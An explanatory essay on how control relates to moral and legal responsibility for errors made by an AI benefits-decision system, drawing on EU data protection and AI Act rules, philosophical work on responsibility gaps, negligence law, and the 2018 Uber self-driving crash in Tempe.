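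People who can point to a decision are in a stronger position. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* covers the February 2025 ruling in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* on how much a company must explain. The court held that the company must describe, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. If it believes this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

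### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so the invented agency's system would count as high-risk if the agency were in the EU.

Article 14 is mainly about design and applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

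The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

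The officer has authority and may have competence and training, but her agency doesn't give her enough support, if support includes enough time to do the job. Article 26 doesn't mention time or set a maximum workload. Still, it would be odd to say that an agency properly supports an overseer when it gives her ten times as many files as she can read.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act demands more than Article 22 of the GDPR. As worded, Article 22 concerns whether a human was involved in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires the human to be able to oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux are right about the wording, but SCHUFA and the regulators' guidelines have narrowed the difference, because a human who is involved only in name satisfies neither rule.

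Baum and Laux also see a problem with making the officer the overseer at all. Oversight means watching a process from outside, and the required sign-off makes her part of it. One person can do both jobs, but they warn that doing so creates conflicts of interest and makes it harder to keep a critical distance. They suggest layered oversight as one remedy, which Gaube and colleagues also recommend.

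As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for benefits systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A public authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply if its system is in use before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly.

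The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. For the next year, a claimant challenging one of the officer's unread refusals under EU law would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### How the three tests compare

| | Command responsibility | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
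|---|---|---|---|
| Main question about control | Could the superior prevent or punish the crimes? | Did a person really make the decision, or did the machine's output settle it? | Can suitable people effectively oversee the system? |
| Who must prove it | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | The organisation must be able to show that it follows data protection principles; a court must still find that there was a particular decision | The provider must show that the system meets the requirements; an authority must establish a breach before it fines anyone |
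| Purpose | To reach those with real power without punishing people for crimes they could not stop | To protect people from automated decisions they cannot understand or challenge | To reduce risks before harm occurs |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

Unused power has opposite effects in criminal law and data protection law. A commander who could have stopped a massacre but did nothing is guilty because he had a duty to act and the power to do so. Under Article 22, the issue is whether a person made the decision about the claimant, so an agency gains little from an officer who could have rejected a recommendation but never looked at it.

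The rules on proof differ because the stakes and the access to evidence differ. A commander may go to prison for crimes that other people committed, so the prosecution has to prove his control beyond reasonable doubt. A benefits claimant can't see how long the officer spent on a file or how the system reached its recommendation, but the agency can keep records of both, so it is reasonable to expect the agency to produce them.

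### Software is not a subordinate

Part of the Čelebići test, which asks whether the person in charge had the material ability to prevent what happened, carries over to AI. A court can look past job titles, check whether anyone acted on a person's instructions, and refuse to treat influence as control. It could ask whether an officer's complaints about an AI system ever led to a change, much as the judges in the Karadžić case asked whether people followed a superior's orders.

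The power to punish does not carry over to software. A commander who learns of a crime too late to prevent it can still have the culprit arrested, which does some justice to the victims and warns other soldiers. Software has no career or liberty to lose, and retraining it or switching it off only prevents further errors. For someone in charge of software, the duty to "prevent or punish" therefore becomes little more than a duty to prevent, and a person who discovers a harmful error afterwards needs a different duty, such as repairing the damage. The closest equivalent in the case law is the superior who cannot discipline anyone but can report crimes to those who will act. Article 26 contains a similar duty to suspend a risky system and inform the authorities.

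Command responsibility also depends on someone else having committed a crime. If a soldier murders a prisoner, a court can consider whether his commander shares responsibility. When software wrongly refuses a claim, there is no guilty subordinate, so a court would have to judge the officer, her managers and the developer each on their own conduct, for example under the law on negligence or unlawful decision-making.

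Some of the evidence that convicted Mucić would also be missing in the officer's case. Guards behaved better when Mucić was in the camp and hid things from him, which suggested that they feared what he could do. The benefits system processes a claim the same way whether or not the officer is in the building.

Finally, an army's chain of command can give a general effective control through several layers of officers, but control over software is often divided among people who do not answer to one another. The benefits officer deciding a claim can reject the software's recommendation but cannot change the system. Her managers can change the threshold for refusal but may not be able to retrain the model. The supplier can retrain it but never sees the claimants' files. Each might truthfully tell a court that they could not have prevented a pattern of wrongful refusals on their own, even if together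 they could have stopped it within a week.

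## When moral responsibility requires control

The benefits officer, her managers and the supplier may still be morally to blame for the wrongful refusals, even if none of them could have stopped the refusals alone. People sometimes deserve blame for harm they could not have prevented, and being able to stop a harm easily is not always enough to make someone blameworthy.

In the invented agency, a manager set the officer's workload at 1,000 files. He knew that she would have time to read about 100 of them and that the system gets about 5% of its recommendations wrong. He could therefore expect about 45 wrong decisions among the 900 she would not read.

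### Conditions for blame and defences against it

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives three widely accepted conditions for blaming someone who failed to meet an obligation. The person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have performed the action or caused the consequence. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this condition causal control, although it requires little more than causal influence. Finally, the person must have known, or should have known, that they were doing wrong or causing unacceptable harm.

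Someone who seems to meet these conditions may still have a defence.

| Defence | What it denies | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | That the person did wrong | Leaving 900 claims unsigned would have kept people with sound claims waiting for money |
| Excuse | That the person is to blame for the wrong | The officer could not have known that this particular recommendation was mistaken |
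| Exemption | That the agent is a fitting target of blame at all | The software cannot recognise moral reasons |

An excuse can fail if the person brought it about. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment he hits someone, but he could have left it at home while he was still sober. He is indirectly to blame for the collision because his lack of control resulted from an earlier choice that he did control. Similarly, the officer's ignorance is a good excuse on her first day, but a weaker one if she has spent a year signing files she hasn't read without telling anyone.

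Unlike Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, Porter and colleagues also require that the person could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of the harm. Harry Frankfurt challenges such requirements in his best-known argument.

### Frankfurt's 1969 case

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt imagined that a man named Black wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing. Suppose Black wants him to shoot a rival. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide and could make him decide differently, but would rather not. Jones decides for his own reasons to shoot the rival, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Black played no part in what he did or why. Jones therefore seems just as much to blame as he would have been without Black.

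Black's position is different. *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) discusses a version with an evil neuroscientist in Black's role and says that the neuroscientist guarantees the outcome without bringing it about. He is not responsible for the act itself, though he may be responsible for preparing to interfere.

Critics such as the philosopher David Widerker ask how Black could know what Jones is going to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, Jones's choice was already settled, and anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open choice will deny that he is to blame. If the sign only makes the decision likely, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers have revised the example in many ways but still disagree about whether any version works.

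A similar case can arise in an office without mind control. Suppose a reviewer at the agency opens a file and sees that the system has wrongly recommended refusing the claim. She recognises the claimant, whom she dislikes, and signs the refusal with pleasure. Unknown to her, a supervisor is ready to overrule any reversal that week, so the claimant would have lost the benefit whatever the reviewer did.

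This spiteful reviewer could have declined to sign, so even Frankfurt's critics can blame her for signing. It is harder to say whether she is also to blame for the claimant's loss, which she could not have prevented.

Her motive matters. Frankfurt thought that having no alternative excuses a person only if they acted solely because they had no alternative. Another reviewer might know about the supervisor and sign in despair because she thinks an objection would achieve nothing. She has a better excuse for the loss than the spiteful reviewer, though she could still have refused to sign and recorded her objection.

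### Guidance control and regulative control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used cases like Frankfurt's to distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control is the ability to do otherwise or to bring about a different result. Guidance control requires only that the action come from the person's own way of deciding, and that this way of deciding respond to reasons.

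They illustrate the difference with a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She turns right because she wants to. If she had tried to go left, the instructor would have used his own controls to take the car right. She has guidance control because she guides the car, but she lacks regulative control because she cannot make it go anywhere else.

To respond to reasons, a person must be able to recognise them and act on them. We test this by keeping the person's way of deciding fixed and changing the reasons. For example, we ask whether the learner would have recognised a reason not to turn, and might have acted on it, if she had seen a child in the road to the right. Guidance control also requires that the decision be the person's own. Someone who signs a refusal because a hypnotist planted the impulse lacks guidance control, even if nobody would have stopped them from doing something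 else.

A person can guide their own hand and still have no control over what follows. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) explains that Fischer and Ravizza therefore add a condition for outcomes, which is that the outcome must depend on the person's action, given the process that actually occurred and ignoring any intervention that never took place.

This test leaves out the supervisor, because he never intervened in the spiteful reviewer's case. Without him, the claimant would have kept the benefit if the reviewer had declined to sign. The reviewer therefore had guidance control over the loss and can be to blame for it. She did not have *effective* control, because in fact she could not have stopped the refusal. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, blame for an outcome does not require effective control over it.

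Suppose another reviewer sees only a name, a recommendation and a button for rejecting the recommendation. The button works and nobody will overrule her, but she cannot open the file or ask anyone about it. This uninformed reviewer has regulative control over every decision, since she could reverse any of them. But when she signs a wrongful refusal, she fails the knowledge condition, so she is not to blame for that refusal. She may be to blame for something else, such as never telling anyone that the review was a pretence.

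The officer falls between these two reviewers. She could have opened any one of the 900 unread files, but only by leaving another file unread. A claimant who objects that she didn't read their file therefore needs to show that she had a reason to choose it over others. She had such a reason if the screen showed that the agency had found the claimant eligible a month earlier. She also chose which 100 files to read. If a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant, she should probably have spent most of her time on the 300 recommended refusals. In that case, she may deserve some blame if she started at the top of the pile instead.

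### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that AI will cause harm for which nobody is to blame, however carefully anyone looks. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made this argument about machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons that commit what would normally be war crimes. Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

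1. An AI system causes serious harm, and blame seems fitting.
2. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
3. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
4. So the makers and users do not deserve blame for what it does.
5. The machine does not deserve blame either, because nobody can punish it.
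6. So blame seems fitting, but there is nobody who deserves it.

Matthias and Sparrow draw different practical conclusions. Matthias thinks that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, so using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He considers simply insisting that the commanding officer is responsible, but objects that commanders would then sometimes bear the whole responsibility for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

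The weakest part of the argument is the step from unpredictability to blamelessness. Nobody in the benefits office could predict which recommendations would be wrong, but the manager could predict how many would be. A shopkeeper who sells old fireworks, knowing that one in twenty explodes early, is not excused by not knowing which ones will. Being unable to predict individual results is an excuse only if the overall risk was also unforeseeable or was low enough to accept. The argument is stronger when a system fails in a way that careful designers and testers had no reason to expect.

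Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies created responsibility gaps before AI did, when several people contributed to a wrong and each had a legitimate excuse. AI adds more participants and software that is hard to predict or explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can expect to escape blame will take less care, and that victims will look for a scapegoat.

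Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, warn against confusing cases where nobody is to blame with cases where somebody is, but it is hard to find out who. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. Similarly, if a claimant can't tell whether the officer, the manager or the supplier was at fault, that is no evidence that all three are blameless.

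It doesn't help any of them much to say "I could not have prevented it alone". Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a chemical into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. If any one of them had held back, the lake would still have been poisoned, so the condition that Fischer and Ravizza set for outcomes seems to clear all three. Most people would say that all three are responsible. (Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them a causal score of 1/2, because one other person would have to hold back before their own dose became decisive.)

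Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker condition, that the person's action must make a difference to the outcome in at least one possible scenario. They admit that this may be too weak. It would exclude very few people in the benefits office, since one can nearly always imagine a scenario where an engineer's or clerk's choice would have been decisive.

### Blameless harm and indirect blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms caused by machines, as with some accidents, and that somebody is indirectly to blame for the rest, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator.

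Their 2024 paper distinguishes operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation does, from enablers, who make the operators' work possible. They imagine a factory where the safety officers and managers fail to put certain safety measures in place. A machine breaks down and injures a worker. The machine's operators have an excuse, because the safety measures were the enablers' job. The enablers are therefore to blame unless they have a defence of their own.

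The officer is an operator and the manager is an enabler. If she signed unread files because he gave her ten times as many as she could read, her excuse raises the question of whether he is to blame. He cannot plead ignorance, since he could expect about 45 wrong decisions. But he might have a justification if the law gave the agency 30 days to decide every claim and he was refused the money for the nine extra officers he needed. In that case, the next people to consider blaming are the head of the agency and perhaps the legislators who set its budget.

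The search for someone to blame may find no one, because every person involved could have reasonably balanced competing obligations. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would then say that nobody is to blame and that no responsibility is missing. This is convincing for a rare and surprising error. It is less convincing when everyone involved expected dozens of errors in every batch, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would need to show that the agency was right to accept that risk.

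They also have a more ambitious argument, that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. A responsibility gap would be a case in which blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame anyone, so there are no such cases.

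The second premise is open to dispute. A debtor who has lost everything still seems to have a reason to repay, even though they cannot. The argument also does not apply to a more modest kind of gap, in which blame only *seems* fitting. People who feel that someone must be to blame for a wrongful refusal may be mistaken, but they are not contradicting themselves.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp suggest why people make this mistake. Sparrow remarks that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reply that a machine with no grasp of morality is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does harm. This reply works only for blaming the machine itself. The adults who put the machine in charge can still be to blame, as can a parent who left a loaded gun where a toddler could reach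 it.

### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the morally guided control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to a risk that nobody should have to accept. A careful driver who has an accident because the sun suddenly dazzles her has no control gap, even if her accident is as bad as one caused by a drunk driver.

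The benefits agency therefore has a control gap if wrongly deciding 5% of claims is an unacceptable risk. That depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does and how quickly an appeal can correct it. Human performance is relevant, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the standard may be higher for machines than for people. A control gap can also exist before any harm occurs. Even if the first batch happened to contain no errors, the agency would still have been taking the risk.

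Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that those who build, run and regulate artificial agents have a duty to close control gaps, and they describe four ways to do it. Applied to the agency, they look like this:

- **Moral agency.** The agency makes sure that it can recognise and act on moral reasons as an organisation, for example by ensuring that complaints reach someone who can change its policy. Giving the software itself this ability is not a realistic option at present.
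- **Meaningful human control.** The manager gives reviewers enough time and evidence to correct the system.
- **Safety engineering.** Engineers add barriers, such as a rule that keeps an existing benefit in payment until someone has read the file.
- **Social control.** Legislators restrict the kinds of claims for which an agency may use the system.

An agency can adopt any of these remedies to start reducing the risk while people still disagree about who was to blame for earlier errors.

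Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far, however, when they say that a control gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by the people who enable it. A control gap is a good reason to look for someone at fault, but it does not prove that anyone is. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define the gap by the level of risk, and a risk can be unacceptably high without anyone having had a way to discover it. Suppose a drug company and its regulator test a medicine properly, and a lethal side effect appears only after ten years. The risk was too high all along, but the company and the regulator may not have neglected any duty.

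*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A "control misalignment" is a problem with how control is distributed. The two call for different remedies. If the agency cannot tell whether the officer opened a file, it needs better records. If it knows that she didn't open it and never had time to, better records won't help, and somebody has to reduce her workload.

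### Too many responsible people

Kiener thinks that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He means responsible in the sense of owing an answer. He argues that a person is answerable for harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. They owe the answer to the people they harmed, whether or not any official body can demand it.

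His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver takes every reasonable precaution but, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. The driver is not to blame. But if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him, he would be treating the child's parents with contempt. They are entitled to ask him what happened, and he should tell them, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

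Kiener builds on Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's obligation to avoid hitting people becomes an obligation to do the next best thing for the parents, which includes answering them. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver is therefore not answerable.

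On Kiener's account, the officer is answerable for every wrongful refusal she signed, even those for which she has a complete excuse, because she contributed to each one and guarding against such errors was part of her job. The manager is answerable too, and so are many of the people who designed, tested and supplied the system. Each is fully answerable. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". The supervisor who stood ready to overrule the spiteful reviewer is not answerable for the claimant's loss, because he never had to act, but he does have to explain why he was standing ready.

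This abundance creates a dilemma, because demanding an answer from dozens of people is impractical, but picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone could resolve it by stepping forward and taking responsibility, which would allow others to hold that person answerable without being unfair.

The dilemma seems less severe in the benefits office. Kiener allows that people who bear more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. It would not be arbitrary for a claimant to approach the manager, whose decision ensured that about 900 files would go unread, before an engineer who tested one part of the software.

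Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that answering for a harm is not the same as being to blame for it, so there may still be nobody to blame. Kiener responds that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why anyone would need blame as well, unless an inquiry finds somebody at fault. This is reasonable in the lorry driver's case, but it does not refute the claim that some harms leave nobody to blame, since that case is one of them. Kiener does show that victims can be owed something even when nobody is to blame.

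### Responsibility that comes before control

Blame concerns what has already happened, but Van de Poel and Sand also consider forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to see to it that something happens. It requires a kind of control: the person must know a process that will work in normal circumstances, and be able to monitor it and step in when necessary. She doesn't have to be able to guarantee the result. The director of a bus company, for example, is responsible for passengers' safety, so she must see that the company hires qualified drivers and inspects its vehicles. If a freak storm overturns a bus, she may still have done everything her responsibility required.

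The manager has this kind of responsibility for the accuracy of the decisions. The review process would not work in normal circumstances, because the officer checks only one file in ten and introduces as many errors as she removes. He is therefore already failing to meet his responsibility, whether or not this month's batch harms anyone.

People can also take on a responsibility before they have the control to fulfil it. Van de Poel and Sand describe a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power over speed limits. Others could not reasonably hold her responsible for road safety, but she can choose to take responsibility for it, and then organise her neighbours or run for the city council to gain the control she needs. Taking on this responsibility is reasonable if she has good grounds to believe that she can gain that control.

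They think that taking on such a responsibility is usually praiseworthy rather than required. It is more likely to be required if the problem is serious or urgent, if the person is unusually well placed to deal with it, or if the person already has a connection to it. All three conditions apply to the officer to some degree. People may go without money they need, she may be the only person who knows which files nobody has read, and she signed the refusals. She cannot fix the system, but she could easily mark those files as unread and tell her manager that they need another check. If she keeps quiet, she can be blamed for her silence, even though she had no control over the errors.

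The agency cannot create the same responsibility by writing it into the officer's contract. According to van de Poel and Sand, others can assign someone a *task* beyond their control, but it becomes a moral responsibility only if the person voluntarily accepts it. Their example is a diplomat whose job is to solve the conflict in the Middle East. A job description that makes the officer "responsible for the accuracy of all decisions" gives her a formal duty, but it does not make it appropriate to blame her for errors she had no way to find.

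### From blame back to control

Many everyday inferences between control and responsibility fail, and the most common ones run from control to blame.

| Inference | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She could have reversed the decision, so she is to blame for it | No | The uninformed reviewer had a working veto but no way of knowing when to use it |
| He had effective control, so he is to blame for the harm | No | He may have allowed it to prevent something worse |
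| She is to blame for the harm, so she could have prevented it | No | The supervisor would have overruled the spiteful reviewer |
| He had no control when the harm occurred, so he is not to blame | No | The drunk driver gave up his control earlier |
| She is to blame for the harm, so she had some control over it at some point | Yes, on most theories | Someone who never had even guidance control, directly or indirectly, has a complete excuse |
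| Nobody is to blame, so nobody owes an explanation | No, if Kiener is right | The lorry driver should answer the child's parents |
| She has no control over the problem, so she has no duty to do anything about it | No | The officer can still report the files that nobody has read |

If a person is to blame for a harm, we can still infer that she had some control, though perhaps not much. She may have had guidance control without any power to prevent the outcome, or she may have controlled an earlier choice that led to the harm. Anyone who blames the officer for a wrongful refusal should therefore be able to point to something she controlled, such as which files she read or whether she reported the rest.

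Some philosophers reject even this inference. Robert Adams argued in *Involuntary Sins* (1985) that people can deserve blame for attitudes they did not choose and cannot simply drop, such as unjustified anger or contempt. If he is right, the spiteful reviewer would deserve blame for her contempt for the claimant even if she could not help feeling it. But blaming her for the lost benefit as well would still require showing that she guided the hand that signed.

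## Who must answer and who pays

A claimant who has gone without money because of a wrongful refusal may want someone to explain the refusal and someone to make up her loss, and may not care much who is to blame. The person who owes her an explanation, the person who owes her money and the person who deserves the blame may be three different people.

### Answering to a forum

An accountable person owes an explanation to a forum, such as a supervisor or a court, but the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of an audit office that exposes waste and leaves parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency. Bovens thinks consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the person is only supplying information.

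The officer, her agency and the software's supplier answer to different forums and know different things.

| Actor | Possible forums | Can explain | Cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | Her supervisor; an appeal tribunal | Her reasons in the 100 files she read, and how she chose them | Why the system recommended refusing a claim she never opened |
| The agency | A court; an audit office; a parliamentary committee | Why it gave her 1,000 files and where it set the threshold for refusal | How the model weighs the facts of a claim, unless the supplier tells it |
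| The supplier | The agency, under their contract; a regulator | How it trained the model and how often the model erred in tests | What happened to a particular claimant, because it never sees the files |

A claimant whose file nobody read needs information from the officer, the agency and the supplier. An appeal tribunal can question the officer but may have no power over the supplier, and the supplier owes its explanations to the agency, not to her.

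Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account, make the person at the top answer for it, make any member answer for it, or judge each person on their own contribution. The third approach would let the tribunal hold the officer to account for the agency's choice of software, but Bovens thinks it suits only special cases, such as a small cabinet that makes decisions together. Judging individual contributions is the fairest way to hand out penalties, but it takes time and good records. The claimant would do best to start with the agency as a whole, because she need not wait for anyone to work out which employee did what. The agency can then get the missing explanation from the supplier, if their contract requires the supplier to provide it.

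Agencies also have the opposite problem of answering to several bodies with different standards, which Bovens calls "many eyes". Auditors may ask whether the agency decides claims cheaply, while a court asks whether it decides them lawfully, so a workload of 1,000 files per officer might satisfy the auditors but not the court.

Accountability concerns what someone has already done. Orders, budgets and rules direct people in advance, and Bovens classes them as control, not accountability, because they don't require anyone to justify their conduct. A tribunal that questions the officer in March cannot change what she signed in January, though it may affect what she signs in April.

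### Paying without control

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a courier runs a red light and hits a cyclist, his employer must normally compensate the cyclist, even if it trained him well and could not have stopped him. Under strict liability, as in the earlier example of the defective product, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

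The courier company and the product's maker had no effective control over the harm and may deserve no blame for it, but there are still good reasons to make them pay. They profit from the activity, they can insure against the cost, and their earlier decisions affect how often accidents happen. For example, the courier company decides how many parcels a courier must deliver in an hour, which gives it some control over the accident rate, though not over the collision with this cyclist.

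Someone can also answer for a decision without paying anything, as when a manager justifies it to a tribunal that finds nothing wrong. A company that settles a lawsuit before the court hears any evidence has paid without explaining its conduct to the court.

Where neither doctrine applies, a victim usually has to prove negligence. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

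*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose half of the system's 50 wrong recommendations are refusals. If the officer reads a random 100 files, about 270 recommended refusals go unread, and about 22 of those are wrong. If each wrong refusal costs a claimant 1,000, the expected loss is 22,000. A second reviewer could read all 270 for 40 each, or 10,800. If she caught nearly every error without adding new ones, the agency would be negligent not to hire her. If she caught only a third of the errors, she would prevent about 7,300 of harm at a cost of 10,800, so the agency would not be negligent and the claimants would bear the loss. The ineffectiveness of human review would then give the agency a defence, unless the court also considered other precautions, such as a better threshold.

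Htin describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see. A doctor cannot check the result, so the doctor is arguably not negligent. Htin would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. This presumption relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A supplier can build a warning about unusual claims into its software once, whereas every agency that buys the software would have to pay people to look for them.

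Htin prefers this to strict liability, which might discourage innovation and open-source development. But a victim would recover nothing from a developer that followed the standard and caused harm anyway. Strict liability would shift that loss to the developer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies a form of strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a missed benefit payment, so the officer's claimants would have to rely on other law.

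### The moral crumple zone

The people who could prevent a loss most cheaply are often far from the accident, while the operator is easy to identify. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame and the legal consequences, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this a moral crumple zone if that person had only limited control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

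Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the plant's steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

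Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room. The plant's managers had also known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running.

Blaming an operator is sometimes justified. To show that someone is a moral crumple zone, we need evidence that they had little control and received more than their share of the blame.

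### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish opens her paper with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk.

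| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It calculates that steering around her is no longer possible, and it suppresses braking |
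| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel, with the car moving at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of how Herzberg had been moving. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Because they worried about false alarms, they programmed it to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, and it gave no warning during that second. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not just reduce its severity. The design relied on the operator to step in.

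Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had her phone streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

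Uber had removed several other protections. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on and the sensors working perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

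The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and a US statute bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She sent the case back for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State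 Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a different phone, and that a crash was bound to happen once Uber had her work without a second employee. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

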